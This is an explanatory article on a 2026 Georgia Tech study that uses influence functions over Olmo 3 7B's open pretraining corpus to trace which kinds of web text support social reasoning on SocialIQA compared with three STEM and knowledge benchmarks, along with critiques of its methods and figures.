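# The Georgia Tech study that traced a language model's social reasoning to its training data

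## The question, the model and the four tests

Social reasoning is the ability to work out people's beliefs, feelings, intentions and likely actions from a described situation. Large language models have some of this ability, although nobody programs it into them. *Capability Provenance in Language Models* (Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026), a study led from the Georgia Institute of Technology, investigated which kinds of training text support it. The team studied Olmo 3 7B, a small model whose training data anyone can download. On SocialIQA, a test of social reasoning, conversational and personal writing, such as question-and-answer threads and pages about family and friends, had an unusually strong influence per document. Technical documentation and academic prose mattered more for three comparison tests. The team then made the model forget the documents that ranked highest for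 SocialIQA, and its score on that test fell further than when it forgot random documents on the same topics.

Eleven people wrote the paper. Six are at Georgia Tech, including the lead author, Glenn Matlin, a doctoral candidate in computer science. Four are at EleutherAI, a research group that develops open models and tools, including the software that computed the influence estimates. The eleventh, Taywon Min, is at KAIST AI, part of the Korea Advanced Institute of Science and Technology. Matlin and Min were also fellows of MATS, a programme that pairs new researchers in AI alignment and security with mentors.

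The team posted a preprint on 17 June 2026. On 3 August it posted a revised version with a new title and checks on two other models. The Conference on Language Modeling (COLM 2026) accepted the paper for its main programme. On 21 August, the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) introduced the study to general readers in *How a Georgia Tech team used the open Olmo stack to trace social reasoning* (2026). Ai2 is the non-profit laboratory that built Olmo 3, so it had an interest in showing what outsiders can do with its releases.

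### Pretraining and attribution

A language model consists of a very large set of adjustable numbers, called weights, and a procedure that uses them to predict text. In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, the model predicts each next word or word fragment in passages from an enormous collection of documents, and a program adjusts the weights slightly to make the true continuation more probable. The result is a base model, which continues text fluently but often fails to do what a user asks. Developers then train it further on instructions and suitable replies to produce an instruct model.

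Matlin and colleagues used both the base and instruct versions of Olmo 3 7B. They used the base model for all work with the training documents and the instruct model for the benchmark questions, because the instruct model followed the test prompts more reliably. They traced the answers only to pretraining text, so their results do not cover what the model learned about people in later training.

Training-data attribution means estimating how much each training document contributed to a model's behaviour. With more than a billion documents, it is impractical to remove each one in turn and retrain the model to see whether its answers change. Removing a single web page would rarely make a visible difference anyway.

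Researchers therefore work with gradients. The gradient of a piece of text is the direction in which training on that text would push the model's weights. Suppose the text is an advice thread in which someone asks how to apologise to a sister. If the push would make the correct answer to a SocialIQA question more probable, the thread gets a positive influence score and is called supportive. If it would make that answer less probable, the score is negative and the thread is suppressive. Even a harmless, well-written document can be suppressive; a good database manual may well be suppressive for questions about hurt feelings. The question and its correct answer are traced together as a unit called a query.

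Such scores are noisy for single documents, so the team averaged them over whole categories of text. Its claims are about those categories, and it cannot identify which document taught the model a particular thing, such as why people apologise.

### What the open release supplied

Many developers publish their models' weights but not their training data, as Alibaba did with Qwen 2.5 and Google with Gemma 3. With only the weights, a researcher can compute the gradient of any text but cannot tell whether the developer trained the model on it. Scoring a set of forum threads against such a model would show how training on them would change the model now. The researcher could only guess whether similar threads had shaped the model originally, or how much of the training data they made up. Researchers therefore need the actual corpus to establish where an ability came from.

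Olmo 3 meets this condition. In its announcement of 20 November 2025, *Olmo 3*, Ai2 uses the term "fully open" only for models whose training data, code and weights are all public. This small class also includes Stanford's Marin and the Swiss model Apertus. Olmo 3 comes in two sizes, with 7 and 32 billion weights, and the Georgia Tech team used the smaller one.

Dolma 3 is the training corpus. The mix used for the 7B model holds about six trillion tokens (words and word fragments). Many documents occur in it more than once because Ai2 repeated text it judged to be of high quality. Matlin and colleagues counted about 1.26 billion distinct documents. Some 76% of the corpus comes from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and 14% from PDF files converted to text. Code, mathematics and scientific papers make up nearly all the rest. The team measured influence for a sample of 5,678,621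 documents, about 0.45% of the distinct ones.

The categories come from WebOrganizer, a labelling scheme by Alexander Wettig and colleagues. It gives each document one of 24 topics and one of 24 formats. Each pair, such as Social Life and Q&A Forum, is one of 576 possible bins. Wettig and colleagues had a large language model sort sample web pages, reviewed the results by hand and redrew the unclear categories. They then trained smaller classifiers to apply the labels at scale. Some categories are broader than their names suggest. Literature includes linguistics, philosophy and the humanities more broadly, and Customer Support covers troubleshooting guides for a general audience. The labels apply only to the web pages and PDFs, which make up about 87% of the distinct documents. The bins exclude the separate collections of code, mathematics, scientific papers and Wikipedia articles.

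The last piece is OLMES, a standard for how to put a benchmark question to a model and score the reply. Small changes in wording can change a model's score, so a shared standard keeps results comparable. The team's descriptions differ on how many worked examples came before each question. The paper lists three for SocialIQA and four for the other tests, while the project page by Matlin and colleagues gives five for all of them. The difference affects how to reproduce the accuracy figures. It matters less for the influence scores because, according to the project page, the team computed the query gradients from the bare questions.

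The team has released the study's materials through a public data page, HCAI-Lab's *Capabilibara* (2026), which lists the query sets, the sampling lists, the influence scores and the models after forgetting. The scores include those for individual documents, which the team had said in the June paper's ethics statement it would withhold to avoid exposing particular training texts. Other researchers can use these scores to check the averages.

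### Four benchmarks in a two-by-two design

The team chose four multiple-choice benchmarks that differ in subject, social or STEM (science, technology, engineering and mathematics), and in type of task. Results on one social test would reveal little, because forum threads that help a model on SocialIQA might help it equally on every test.

| | Reasoning | Knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Social | SocialIQA (10,000 queries) | MMLU Social Sciences (3,077 queries) |
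| STEM | ARC-Challenge (1,172 queries) | MMLU STEM (3,018 queries) |

*SOCIAL IQA* (Sap, Rashkin and colleagues, 2019) introduced the first of these, a set of 37,588 questions about everyday situations. In one of them, Alex has "spilled the food she just prepared all over the floor." The question asks what Alex will want to do next, and the options are to taste the food, mop up, or run around in the mess. The correct answer is to mop up.

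The questions were based on ATOMIC, a database of some 24,000 short events with their likely causes and effects. Workers on the online marketplace Mechanical Turk turned a bare event, such as "PersonX" spilling something, into a sentence with a name and an object. Other workers expanded the sentence into a fuller situation, adapted a question about it and wrote correct answers.

Wrong answers are harder to produce, because people who try to write one tend to give it away by its tone. Sap and colleagues collected some wrong answers by asking for them directly and others by a method they call question-switching. They asked workers a different question about the same situation, such as what Alex needed to do before the spill. A reply such as "getting ready to eat" is sensible and on topic, but wrong about what Alex will want to do next. Three further workers then answered each question meant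 for the training portion of the set. The researchers counted the majority answer as correct and dropped questions that had no majority. The questions ask about wants, emotional reactions, character, motives, needs and effects on people. None of these types is directly about what somebody believes, so SocialIQA covers only part of social reasoning.

ARC-Challenge is a science test. Clark, Cowhey and colleagues (2018), in *Think you have Solved Question Answering?*, gathered 7,787 questions that educators had written for schoolchildren, and put into the Challenge Set only those that two simple programs both got wrong. One program searched for matching text and the other relied on which words tend to occur together. In one item, which appears in *Benchmarking EngGPT2-16B-A3B against Comparable Italian and International Open-source LLMs* (2026), George wants to warm his hands quickly by rubbing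 them, and the test-taker must choose the skin surface that will produce the most heat. The answer is dry palms, and the wrong options are palms that are wet, oily or covered with lotion.

The two knowledge tests are parts of MMLU, which Dan Hendrycks and colleagues presented in *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (2020). Students collected its questions, which cover 57 subjects, from free online sources such as practice material for professional and school exams. The social sciences part includes sociology, psychology, macroeconomics and US foreign policy. The STEM part ranges from high school biology to machine learning.

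If social reasoning were only a matter of knowing facts about society, SocialIQA and MMLU Social Sciences should draw on similar kinds of text. If reasoning had a common source whatever its subject, SocialIQA should resemble ARC-Challenge. The design also allows a comparison of whether social and STEM subjects differ more on the reasoning tests or on the knowledge tests. The study found that the other three tests resembled one another, but SocialIQA resembled none of them.

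### How well the labels fit

All of this assumes that the tests measure the abilities named in the table's headings, and there are good reasons to doubt that. Clark and colleagues themselves describe ARC as requiring both knowledge and reasoning. George's problem can hardly be solved without knowing that friction produces heat and that water and oil reduce friction, and it takes little reasoning once one knows this. The selection rule for the Challenge Set does not isolate reasoning either, because it picks questions that two programs got wrong in 2018, for whatever reason.

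In *A Systematic Classification of Knowledge, Reasoning, and Context within the ARC Dataset*, Boratko, Padigela and colleagues (2018) tried to sort the questions more carefully. They explicitly defined the kinds of knowledge and reasoning and had ten annotators apply the definitions. They also found that a collection of science sentences released with the test often contained enough to support the right answer, even when a naive search returned irrelevant sentences. Such questions are difficult at least partly because the relevant fact is hard to find.

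The knowledge label has the opposite problem, because some of the questions require more than recalling facts. *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions* (2025) lists abstract algebra, college mathematics and college physics among the subjects in MMLU STEM, and a new algebra problem has to be worked out. Ai2's article calls the two MMLU sets tests of factual knowledge, a description that fits sociology better than calculus.

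Knowing how people usually behave helps a model on SocialIQA, but so does some sensitivity to wording. Sap and colleagues trained BERT-large, a strong language model of the time, on the test and then removed both the situation and the question, leaving only the three answers. It still chose correctly 45.5% of the time, compared with 33.3% for guessing, so the answers alone give some clue to which one is correct, despite the question-switching. With the situation and question included, the model reached 66.0% on the same questions, and people reached about 87% on a sample of them.

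This problem may be somewhat worse in the Georgia Tech study, because its 10,000 SocialIQA queries come from the benchmark's training questions rather than the ones researchers normally use for evaluation. Sap and colleagues had five more workers check the evaluation questions and used a classifier to discard those that were easy to answer from style alone, but they did neither for the training questions.

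The subject labels are loose too. SocialIQA is about friends, hosts, neighbours and people in lifts, whereas MMLU Social Sciences is about academic disciplines, and a student can master macroeconomics without understanding why Alex reaches for a mop. ARC and both parts of MMLU use questions in the style of school, university or professional exams, while SocialIQA uses short stories about named people, written by online workers. SocialIQA therefore differs from the other three in tone and setting as well as in the ability it is supposed to test, and a design with one benchmark in each cell of the table cannot separate these differences. If SocialIQA draws on different text, the cause could be social reasoning, everyday narrative or the absence of exam language. A fifth benchmark of crowd-written stories about practical tasks, such as unblocking a drain, would have helped to identify the cause.

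## How influence was measured across 5.68 million documents

For each benchmark, the Georgia Tech team measured how strongly a typical document in each bin pushes Olmo 3 7B towards the correct answers. To do this, the team cleaned and labelled the training corpus, sampled documents from every bin, computed a gradient for each document and compared it with the gradients of the benchmark questions.

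### Cleaning, labelling and sampling

Ai2 distributes the Dolma 3 training mix as 65,718 files with about 3.87 billion entries in total, many of them repeats. Matlin and colleagues removed the repeats with a Bloom filter, a compact record of the document identifiers already processed. A Bloom filter catches every repeat but occasionally flags a new identifier as a repeat. The team set this error rate at 0.1%, so the filter may have discarded about a million documents that had no duplicate, too few to affect the results. The team kept 1,263,587,168 documents.

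Two classifiers, one for topic and one for format, then labelled the 1,098,646,162 documents that came from web pages and PDFs. The separate collections, such as code and mathematics, have no labels and so got no influence scores. This probably matters more for the STEM tests than for SocialIQA, because a page of worked algebra from the mathematics collection could prepare a model well for MMLU STEM but would have no influence score.

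The largest bin, academic writing about science and technology, holds 44.44 million documents, and the smallest, technical documentation about social life, holds 436. A random sample of the corpus would therefore contain a lot of scientific prose and almost nothing from the rare bins. When the team drew such a sample for comparison, with the same total number of documents, 426 of the 576 bins contributed fewer than 10,000 documents each.

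The study therefore sampled 10,000 documents from each bin, or all of them if the bin had fewer. Seventeen bins had fewer, mostly those for documentation and legal notices on topics where such documents are rare, and three of these had under 1,000. The resulting working set has 5,678,621 documents and about 10.5 billion tokens. Equal samples make the bins comparable document for document, but they don't show how much of each kind of text the model was trained on.

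### Influence functions

To test directly whether an advice thread about quarrelling flatmates helped a model answer a SocialIQA question, a researcher would retrain the model without the thread and compare the answers. *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) showed how to estimate the result without retraining, using a technique from robust statistics. The method calculates how the trained model would change if one training item had very slightly more weight. Removing an item from a set of *n* lowers its weight by 1/*n*, so the same calculation with a negative change in weight estimates the effect of removal.

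In the notation of this field, with *x* for the training document and *q* for the query, the estimate is:

influence(*x*, *q*) = *g*(*q*)ᵀ *H*⁻¹ *g*(*x*)

Here *g*(*x*) is the change that training on the document makes to the model's weights, and *g*(*q*) is the change that would make the correct answer more probable. If the two point in the same direction, training on the document helps with the question. The term between them, *H*⁻¹, is the inverse of the Hessian, a matrix that describes how sharply the model's total error on its training data curves as the weights move in each direction.

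Koh and Liang explain the inverse Hessian as the "resistance" of the other training items. If a document pushes the weights in a direction that would worsen the model's predictions on thousands of other documents, their resistance keeps the change small. If moving in that direction would barely affect those predictions, the same push changes the weights much more. In one experiment, Koh and Liang used a program that distinguished handwritten ones from sevens. Without the Hessian, every training image of a seven appeared to help the program recognise a seven. With the Hessian included, many sevens turned out to do harm, because they were odd enough to lower the program's confidence when it classified an ordinary seven.

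In Matlin and colleagues' study, a positive influence score means that removing the document should make the model less confident in the answer, and a negative score means that removing it should make the model more confident. *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions* (Han, Wallace and Tsvetkov, 2020) uses the same convention. The sign is easy to get backwards because Koh and Liang use the opposite convention, measuring the change in the model's error, so a negative number means lower error.

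Koh and Liang tested the estimates on a simple classifier of handwritten digits. They took the 500 training images with the largest estimated influence on one test image and removed them one at a time, retraining the classifier after each removal. The predicted changes closely matched the actual ones. The mathematics assumes that training has reached the lowest possible error and that the error surface is shaped like a single bowl. Neither is true of a large language model, whose error surface has many valleys and whose training stops well before the bottom of any of them. The Hessian would also be too large to store or invert, since for a model with seven billion weights it would have about 49 billion billion entries.

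### TrackStar

TrackStar reduces the computation needed to measure influence enough to make it practical for pretraining data. Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024) developed it at Google DeepMind. In *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, they used it to search 365 million web passages for the ones that influenced a model with eight billion weights. Matlin and colleagues ran TrackStar with Bergson, an open-source library from EleutherAI described in *Bergson* (Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues, 2026). Lucia Quirke, Louis Jaburi and Stella Biderman helped write both the library and the Georgia Tech study.

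TrackStar runs a document through the base model, measures how badly the model predicts each token, and calculates how each weight in the model's main matrices would have to change to improve the prediction. The sum of these changes over all the tokens is the document's gradient. For a query, TrackStar counts only the tokens of the correct answer and uses the question as context. Chang and colleagues also divide each component of the gradient by its usual size, because a few weights have very large gradients for almost any text and would otherwise dominate the comparison.

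**Random projection.** A full gradient has billions of components, too many to store for millions of documents. The program therefore multiplies each matrix's part of the gradient by random tables of +1s and −1s, which compresses that part to a 16-by-16 grid of 256 numbers. This roughly preserves angles, so if two gradients pointed the same way, their compressed versions usually still do. Stronger compression adds more noise. Chang and colleagues kept 65,536 numbers per document, and the results for their largest model were still improving at that size.

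It is unclear exactly how far the Georgia Tech team compressed its gradients. The paper gives 256 numbers for each of Olmo's more than 200 matrices, which comes to over 50,000 numbers per document, close to what Chang and colleagues kept. But it also reports about 8 kilobytes of storage per document, which holds only about 2,000 numbers at the stated precision. If the smaller figure is right, the scores are much noisier.

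The preconditioner stands in for the inverse Hessian. It finds the directions in which gradients tend to be large and shrinks every gradient in those directions. Matlin and colleagues computed one preconditioner from 100,000 random training documents and another from the benchmark queries, then combined them.

All questions in a benchmark share a layout, so part of each query's gradient reflects that layout rather than the question's subject. A document that happened to resemble the layout could then score highly for every question. TrackStar's correction from the queries reduces this effect by weakening about 1,000 of the strongest directions that the queries have in common. Chang and colleagues tested the correction on simple facts, such as the country in which a college is located. They searched a collection of Wikipedia sentences and counted how often a sentence stating the fact appeared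 among the ten highest-scoring ones. The correction raised this from 41% of facts to 50%.

That test does not show whether the correction suits the Georgia Tech study. Features that queries share are a distraction when a researcher is tracing single facts. But Matlin and colleagues wanted to trace an ability that thousands of queries share, and some of the common directions in SocialIQA's gradients may well represent reasoning about people. Weakening those directions to reduce the effect of the layout could also remove part of what the team was looking for.

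The program then rescales the gradients to length 1, so that only their direction counts. Without this step, long or unusual documents with very large gradients rank at the top of every list. When Chang and colleagues searched the 365 million web passages, a passage supporting the fact reached the top ten for only 1.5% of facts without rescaling and 39% with it.

**The dot product.** Finally, the program multiplies the matching components of the document's gradient and the query's gradient and adds up the results:

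*s*(*x*, *q*) = Σₖ *g*ₖ(*x*) · *g*ₖ(*q*)

The sum runs over the model's matrices, numbered by *k*, and each *g*ₖ is now the compressed, corrected and rescaled gradient for one matrix. If the document's overall gradient is at right angles to the answer's, the score is zero and the document has no estimated effect on the answer.

### From document scores to z-scores

The team did not need a separate score for every pairing of a document with a question. For each benchmark, the program averages the query gradients and compares each document with that average. A dot product is a sum of products, so the result is the same as scoring the document against every question and averaging the scores. Matlin and colleagues then average over the documents in each bin:

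*I*(*b*) = (1/*n*) Σ *s*(*x*, *q̄*)

In this formula, *b* is the bin, *n* is the number of sampled documents in it, *q̄* is the average of the queries, and the sum runs over the bin's documents.

Suppose gradients have only two components and the averaged SocialIQA query is (0.6, 0.8). The bin for question-and-answer threads about social life contains two documents. The first, about making up after a quarrel, has the gradient (0.8, 0.6). Its score is 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.96, which is strongly supportive. The second, about seating plans for weddings, has the gradient (−1, 0), and its score is 0.6 × (−1) + 0.8 × 0 = −0.6. The bin's mean is (0.96 − 0.6) / 2 = 0.18, so a bin with a modest mean can contain documents with strong and opposite effects.

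A mean of 0.18 is hard to interpret by itself because the typical size of the scores differs between benchmarks. The team therefore converts each mean into a z-score by subtracting the average of all 576 bin means for that benchmark and dividing by their standard deviation. If the bin means in the example averaged 0.02 with a standard deviation of 0.08, the bin's z-score would be (0.18 − 0.02) / 0.08 = 2, so its documents would be, on average, two standard deviations more supportive than those of the average bin.

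A z-score of zero marks the average bin, whose mean influence may not be zero. With the same figures, a bin with a mean of 0.01 would get a z-score of about −0.13, although its documents are slightly supportive on balance. Matlin and colleagues describe the original scores as roughly symmetrical around zero, so the sign of a large z-score should still be a fair guide to whether a bin's documents are supportive on balance, but the sign of a z-score near zero is not.

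One extreme bin can also reduce the differences among the other bins' z-scores. For any benchmark, the squares of the 576 z-scores add up to about 576. SocialIQA's highest bin has a z-score of 16, which squared is 256, or 44% of the total. The z-scores of the remaining SocialIQA bins therefore differ less than they would without that bin.

### Two versions of the model in one score

The document gradients come from the base model, which makes sense because the documents are pretraining data and pretraining produced that model. The query gradients come from the instruct model, which follows the test prompts more reliably. Both models have the same arrangement of weights, so their gradients can be compared component by component.

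The weights differ, however, because instruction training changed them. If the pretraining data had been slightly different, instruction training would have started from different weights, and it might have enlarged that difference, shrunk it or changed its direction. A full calculation would need a second Hessian for this later stage. Matlin and colleagues follow a design by Ruis and colleagues and replace that Hessian with the identity matrix, which leaves any vector it multiplies unchanged. In effect, they assume that instruction training preserves any change from pretraining.

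The researchers chose this approximation to avoid adding a correction they had not measured, and they also computed scores with base-model queries to check calibration. The approximation is safest for abilities that instruction training barely changed. Instruction training consists largely of conversations with users, so it may have changed how the model reasons about people more than how it recalls physics. If so, the approximation would be worse for SocialIQA than for the STEM tests.

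### The cost

The whole study took the equivalent of about 37,000 hours, or more than four years, on a single Nvidia H200, a data-centre GPU. Computing the document gradients took 20,000 of those hours, labelling the corpus took 8,000, and the later experiments in forgetting took 6,000. The rest went on trial runs, the preconditioner and benchmark tests.

The gradients take a lot of computation to produce, but they can be reused. Bergson saves them in an index, so to trace a new benchmark the team only has to compute gradients for its questions and take dot products, which ordinary processors can do. Computing the query gradients for six benchmarks took 20 GPU-hours in total. Extending the index to the whole de-duplicated corpus would take about 4.5 million GPU-hours at the same rate per document.

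### How far to trust the estimates

Matlin and colleagues warn that influence estimates can change with the modelling assumptions, the choice of documents to compare and noise in the gradients. For this, they cite *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, by Basu, Pope and Feizi (2021), a 2023 study of language models by Grosse and colleagues, and DATE-LM, a 2025 benchmark for attribution methods.

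The library's own tests support this. Quirke and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, on text from Wikipedia and retrained it 400 times to see how changes in the training data affected its predictions. They checked how well each attribution method had predicted the order of the results, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no relation. TrackStar scored 0.18, while MAGIC, a method that traces the calculation back through every step of training, scored 0.98. To use MAGIC on Olmo's pretraining data, the Georgia Tech team would have had to repeat the pretraining and save the model's state along the way.

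A score of 0.18 is low, even though TrackStar had the advantage of keeping 1,024 numbers per matrix in that test, four times as many as in the Georgia Tech study. The score came from fine-tuning a small model rather than pretraining a large one, so it may not carry over to Olmo 3. Checking would require retraining Olmo 3 hundreds of times, which is not feasible.

Chang and colleagues, who added documents instead of removing them, got more encouraging results. They gave their largest model one extra training step on a high-scoring passage and measured how much more probable the correct answer became. The average gain was 2.11 percentage points for passages from TrackStar and 0.83 for passages from an ordinary keyword search. TrackStar can therefore find text that moves a model in the intended direction, but some of its results are strange. For the fact that Cadillac originated in Detroit,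 its top passage was an announcement of a podcast about comics. In other cases it returned long or repetitive passages with hardly any connection to the question. Chang and colleagues suspect that many faintly relevant sentences can add up to a high score.

Matlin and colleagues reply that averages over bins are much steadier than single scores, which is plainly right for random noise. If the errors in different documents' scores are independent, the error in an average shrinks with the square root of the number of documents. It is a hundredth of the single-score error in a full bin of 10,000 documents, and about a twentieth in the smallest bin, which has 436. The real improvement must be somewhat smaller, because many web documents come from the same sites and share templates, so their errors are partly the same. Anyone can check this with HCAI-Lab's released document scores by splitting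 each bin at random and comparing the averages of the two halves.

Even if the halves agreed, the averages could still be wrong. If the method overrates every document of a certain kind, the average of 10,000 of them will also be too high. Measuring influence at the end of training could cause this kind of bias. Chang and colleagues noticed that TrackStar did worse on the most common facts, and suggest that a model learns these early, so the relevant documents have little effect on it by the end of training. Simple stories in which people apologise, take offence or thank each other could get low scores for the same reason, even though Olmo 3 may have learned a great deal from them in the first weeks of training.

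A bin's average also estimates only the effect of one more or one fewer document of that kind, so it is a poor guide to what the model would be like without the whole bin. Quirke and colleagues state that their methods assume that removing a group of documents has roughly the same effect as the separate removals added together. But Basu, You and Feizi (2019), in *On Second-Order Group Influence Functions for Black-Box Predictions*, point out that removing a large group can change a model a lot, and that estimates based on tiny changes can then be quite inaccurate. For example, if 10,000 advice threads all teach that people like to receive an apology, removing any one of them makes no difference, but removing all of them might.

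#### Document length

Rescaling gradients to unit length stops long documents from scoring higher just because they are long, but it does not make them comparable with short ones. The team's settings limit each batch of text to 1,024 tokens and cut off the rest, so it seems no document could have contributed more than its first 1,024 tokens. The average document in the working set has about 1,850. On those figures, the program used at most 5.8 billion of the 10.5 billion tokens, and at least 45% of the text had no effect on the scores.

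The amount of text lost varies widely between bins. Academic documents about science and technology average nearly 6,900 tokens, so the gradient for a typical one reflects only the opening 15%, which in a research paper means the abstract and introduction but not the methods, derivations or results. Customer support pages about literature average only 245 words, and the program could process most of them whole. A difference in influence between these two bins therefore partly reflects the comparison of the beginnings of papers with complete short texts.

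#### Wrong labels

Matlin and colleagues report that the classifiers assign the right topic to 93.5% of documents and the right format to 91.8%. If the two kinds of error are independent, both labels are right for about 86%. The real figure is probably lower, because "right" means only that a classifier agreed with the much larger language model that labeled its training data, and the test used only web pages on which that model was at least 75% confident. The test therefore excluded ambiguous pages and PDFs. Accuracy on the hardest format was 80.5%.

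Misclassified documents matter much more in small bins, which can fill up with documents that belong in larger ones. The corpus contains 10.7 million pieces of creative writing on the topic of literature and only about 34,000 documents labelled as customer support on the same topic. If the format classifier mistook just three in every thousand of those stories and poems for customer support, they would make up almost all of the smaller bin. The classifiers' overall accuracy figures cannot rule this out, so the only way to find out what a rare bin contains is to read some of its documents.

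## Which kinds of text support which tests

The 576 z-scores for a benchmark make up its influence profile. ARC-Challenge and the two MMLU tests have similar profiles, with their highest scores on technical documentation, legal notices and academic writing. For SocialIQA, documentation matters less, and some conversational and personal text scores high. Its profile also contains one very large value, for a small bin of pages that the classifiers labelled as customer support about literature. Several of the study's findings depend heavily on that bin, but others hold without it.

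### How similar the profiles are

Matlin and colleagues compared the profiles in pairs, using the ordinary (Pearson) correlation. It is 1 when two profiles rise and fall together exactly, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. With z-scores the calculation is short. Multiply each bin's score on test *A* by its score on test *B*, then average the products over all the bins:

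*r*(*A*, *B*) = (1/576) Σ *z*(*A*, *b*) · *z*(*B*, *b*)

The correlation rises when a bin scores high on both tests or low on both, and falls when it scores high on one and low on the other.

SocialIQA's profile correlates at 0.06 with the profile for MMLU Social Sciences, 0.22 with the one for ARC-Challenge and 0.09 with the one for MMLU STEM. The profiles for those three tests correlate with one another at 0.76 to 0.86, according to the paper's main text. The square of a correlation is the share of the variation in one profile that a straight-line relation to the other accounts for. That share is under 5% for each pair that includes SocialIQA and 58% to 74% for the other pairs.

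The figure of 0.06 is the most informative. It suggests that social reasoning takes more than knowing facts about society, since MMLU Social Sciences resembles the two STEM tests instead.

The team measured how much SocialIQA differs from the other three tests by taking the average correlation among those three and subtracting SocialIQA's average correlation with them. A test that resembles the others as much as they resemble one another would score zero. SocialIQA scores +0.52, and none of the other tests scores above zero on the same measure. Averaging the bins by format or by topic first gives similar results for SocialIQA, +0.62 and +0.51.

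To estimate the uncertainty in the +0.52, the team 10,000 times drew 576 bins at random from the full set, allowing repeats, and recalculated the statistic. The 95% interval runs from 0.23 to 0.76. The team also shuffled the four tests' scores within each bin 10,000 times to see how often a value this large would appear if it didn't matter which test a score came from. The p-value was about 0.0001, the lowest that 10,000 shuffles can produce.

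The published figures are not quite consistent, however. SocialIQA's three correlations average 0.12, so a statistic of 0.52 requires the other three tests to correlate at 0.64 on average. That is impossible if their lowest correlation is 0.76, as the main text reports. With the main text's range, the statistic would be between 0.67 and 0.70. Two figure captions give the range as 0.53 to 0.86, which is consistent with 0.52 if two of the three correlations are close to 0.53.

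The later data page from HCAI-Lab still gives the range as 0.76 to 0.86 and lists SocialIQA's highest correlation as 0.21. The paper mentions that the team at first scored ARC against only part of the working set, so the captions and the statistic may be left over from an earlier calculation. Whichever range is right, SocialIQA's highest correlation is well below the lowest one among the other tests.

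### The leading formats and topics

A format's overall standing on a test is its average z-score across all 24 topics. These are the three highest and three lowest formats for each test.

| Test | Highest formats | Lowest formats |
|---|---|---|
| SocialIQA | Customer Support +1.07, Documentation +0.44, FAQ +0.35 | News Article −0.62, Knowledge Article −0.53, Truncated −0.38 |
| MMLU Social Sciences | Documentation +2.40, Academic Writing +1.10, Legal Notices +1.08 | News Article −1.02, Audio Transcript −0.51, News (Organization) −0.49 |
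| ARC-Challenge | Documentation +1.97, Academic Writing +0.66, Truncated +0.56 | Comment Section −0.68, News Article −0.63, News (Organization) −0.58 |
| MMLU STEM | Documentation +2.29, Legal Notices +1.24, Academic Writing +0.57 | News Article −0.75, Listicle −0.64, Nonfiction Writing −0.54 |

Documentation, which includes manuals, README files and reference pages for programmers, leads by a wide margin on three of the tests and comes second on SocialIQA. The paper's main text and HCAI-Lab's page both list Customer Support, FAQ and Q&A Forum as the leading formats for SocialIQA and omit Documentation. Those three are more characteristic of SocialIQA than Documentation is, but Documentation scores higher than two of them.

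Journalism does badly on every test, though with scores this close to the average it may still be slightly supportive.

Some of the high scores are hard to explain from the documents' content. Legal notices, which include terms of service, privacy policies and licences, are twice as supportive for MMLU STEM as academic writing is. Some of these notices may actually be technical regulations, since those on industrial topics average more than 5,700 words. Truncated pages, the remains of articles behind a paywall or a login, come third for ARC-Challenge, though they have no obvious connection with school science. Formal style may account for part of the influence, because exam questions and licence agreements both use careful, impersonal prose.

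Text on Industrial and Science & Technology topics strongly supports the three similar tests but supports SocialIQA much less. Literature and Social Life have positive averages on SocialIQA and negative averages on the other tests. Social Life, which covers family, friends, relationships and community, scores 0.59 higher on SocialIQA than on the average of the other tests, with a 95% interval of 0.33 to 0.85. The difference for Literature is larger, at 1.09, but its interval of 0.01 to 2.94 barely excludes zero.

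The highest-ranked individual bins overlap in a similar pattern. Industrial documentation ranks first for ARC-Challenge and both MMLU tests, and second for SocialIQA. The two MMLU tests share 17 of their top 20 bins, and each shares 14 with ARC-Challenge. SocialIQA shares only eight with ARC-Challenge, seven with MMLU Social Sciences and six with MMLU STEM. These counts come from comparing the paper's lists of top bins. They depend only on how the bins rank, so one very large score cannot distort them much.

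The shared bins are nearly all documentation, legal notices or tables of data. Such bins rank second to eighth for SocialIQA, so much of the text that supports it also supports the other tests. The first bins with an intuitive link to social reasoning are question-and-answer threads about social life, which rank ninth, and pages about social life on which people introduce themselves, which rank tenth. Neither is in the top 20 for any other test.

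Matlin and colleagues describe SocialIQA's support as more evenly spread over topics and formats than that of the other tests. The table supports this, since SocialIQA's format averages fall within a narrower range. SocialIQA also has more bins whose average influence the team could not distinguish from zero after correcting for the number of bins tested. But one bin's extremely high value makes the support look more even than it is, because it shrinks all of SocialIQA's other z-scores. That bin also accounts for so much of the variation that, in another sense, SocialIQA has the least even profile of the four tests.

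### Are stories enough?

Narrative form alone does not explain SocialIQA's profile, even though its questions are tiny stories. Creative Writing, which covers short stories, novel chapters, poetry and song lyrics, averages close to zero on SocialIQA, and its difference between SocialIQA and the other tests is small enough to be chance.

This result weakens part of the study's summary. The paper describes the text that supports SocialIQA as "narrative" and "interpersonal", as does Ai2's article, but the evidence is better for "interpersonal" than for "narrative". Some fiction scores high, such as creative writing about home and hobbies, which ranks 14th among SocialIQA's bins. But creative writing on most of the other 23 topics must score near or below the average to bring the format's score down to zero.

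Creative Writing is an imperfect check. It mixes fiction with verse and lyrics, and averaging over topics gives stories about computer hardware as much weight as stories about families. The program probably also cut off long chapters before their characters had interacted much.

As a second check, the team cites the topic Transportation, which is also near zero, as evidence that not all human-centred topics support SocialIQA. But Transportation covers cars, aviation, shipping and logistics, and few people would have expected it to teach a model about feelings. A topic such as Religion or Health would be a better comparison, because people writing about it often describe their own lives.

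### Literature and Customer Support

The highest bin for SocialIQA combines the topic Literature with the format Customer Support. Its z-score of +16.00 is extremely high, even though the bin itself helped to enlarge the standard deviation. The same bin is suppressive for the other tests, strongly for MMLU's social sciences (−7.31) and STEM (−5.75) parts and more mildly for ARC-Challenge (−1.92). On the project page, Matlin and colleagues present this reversal as one of the study's main findings.

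According to the paper, this customer support bin holds short, dialogue-rich questions and answers from book clubs. The format classifier has to put every page into one of 24 formats, and a short reply to a reader's question may look more like customer support than any of the others.

Such pages could plausibly help because book-club exchanges resemble SocialIQA questions. The exchanges often concern why a character did something or how a reader felt about it, and the answers are short. SocialIQA also presents a person, asks about a motive or a reaction, and expects a brief answer. A model trained on many such exchanges might well assign a higher probability to the correct completions.

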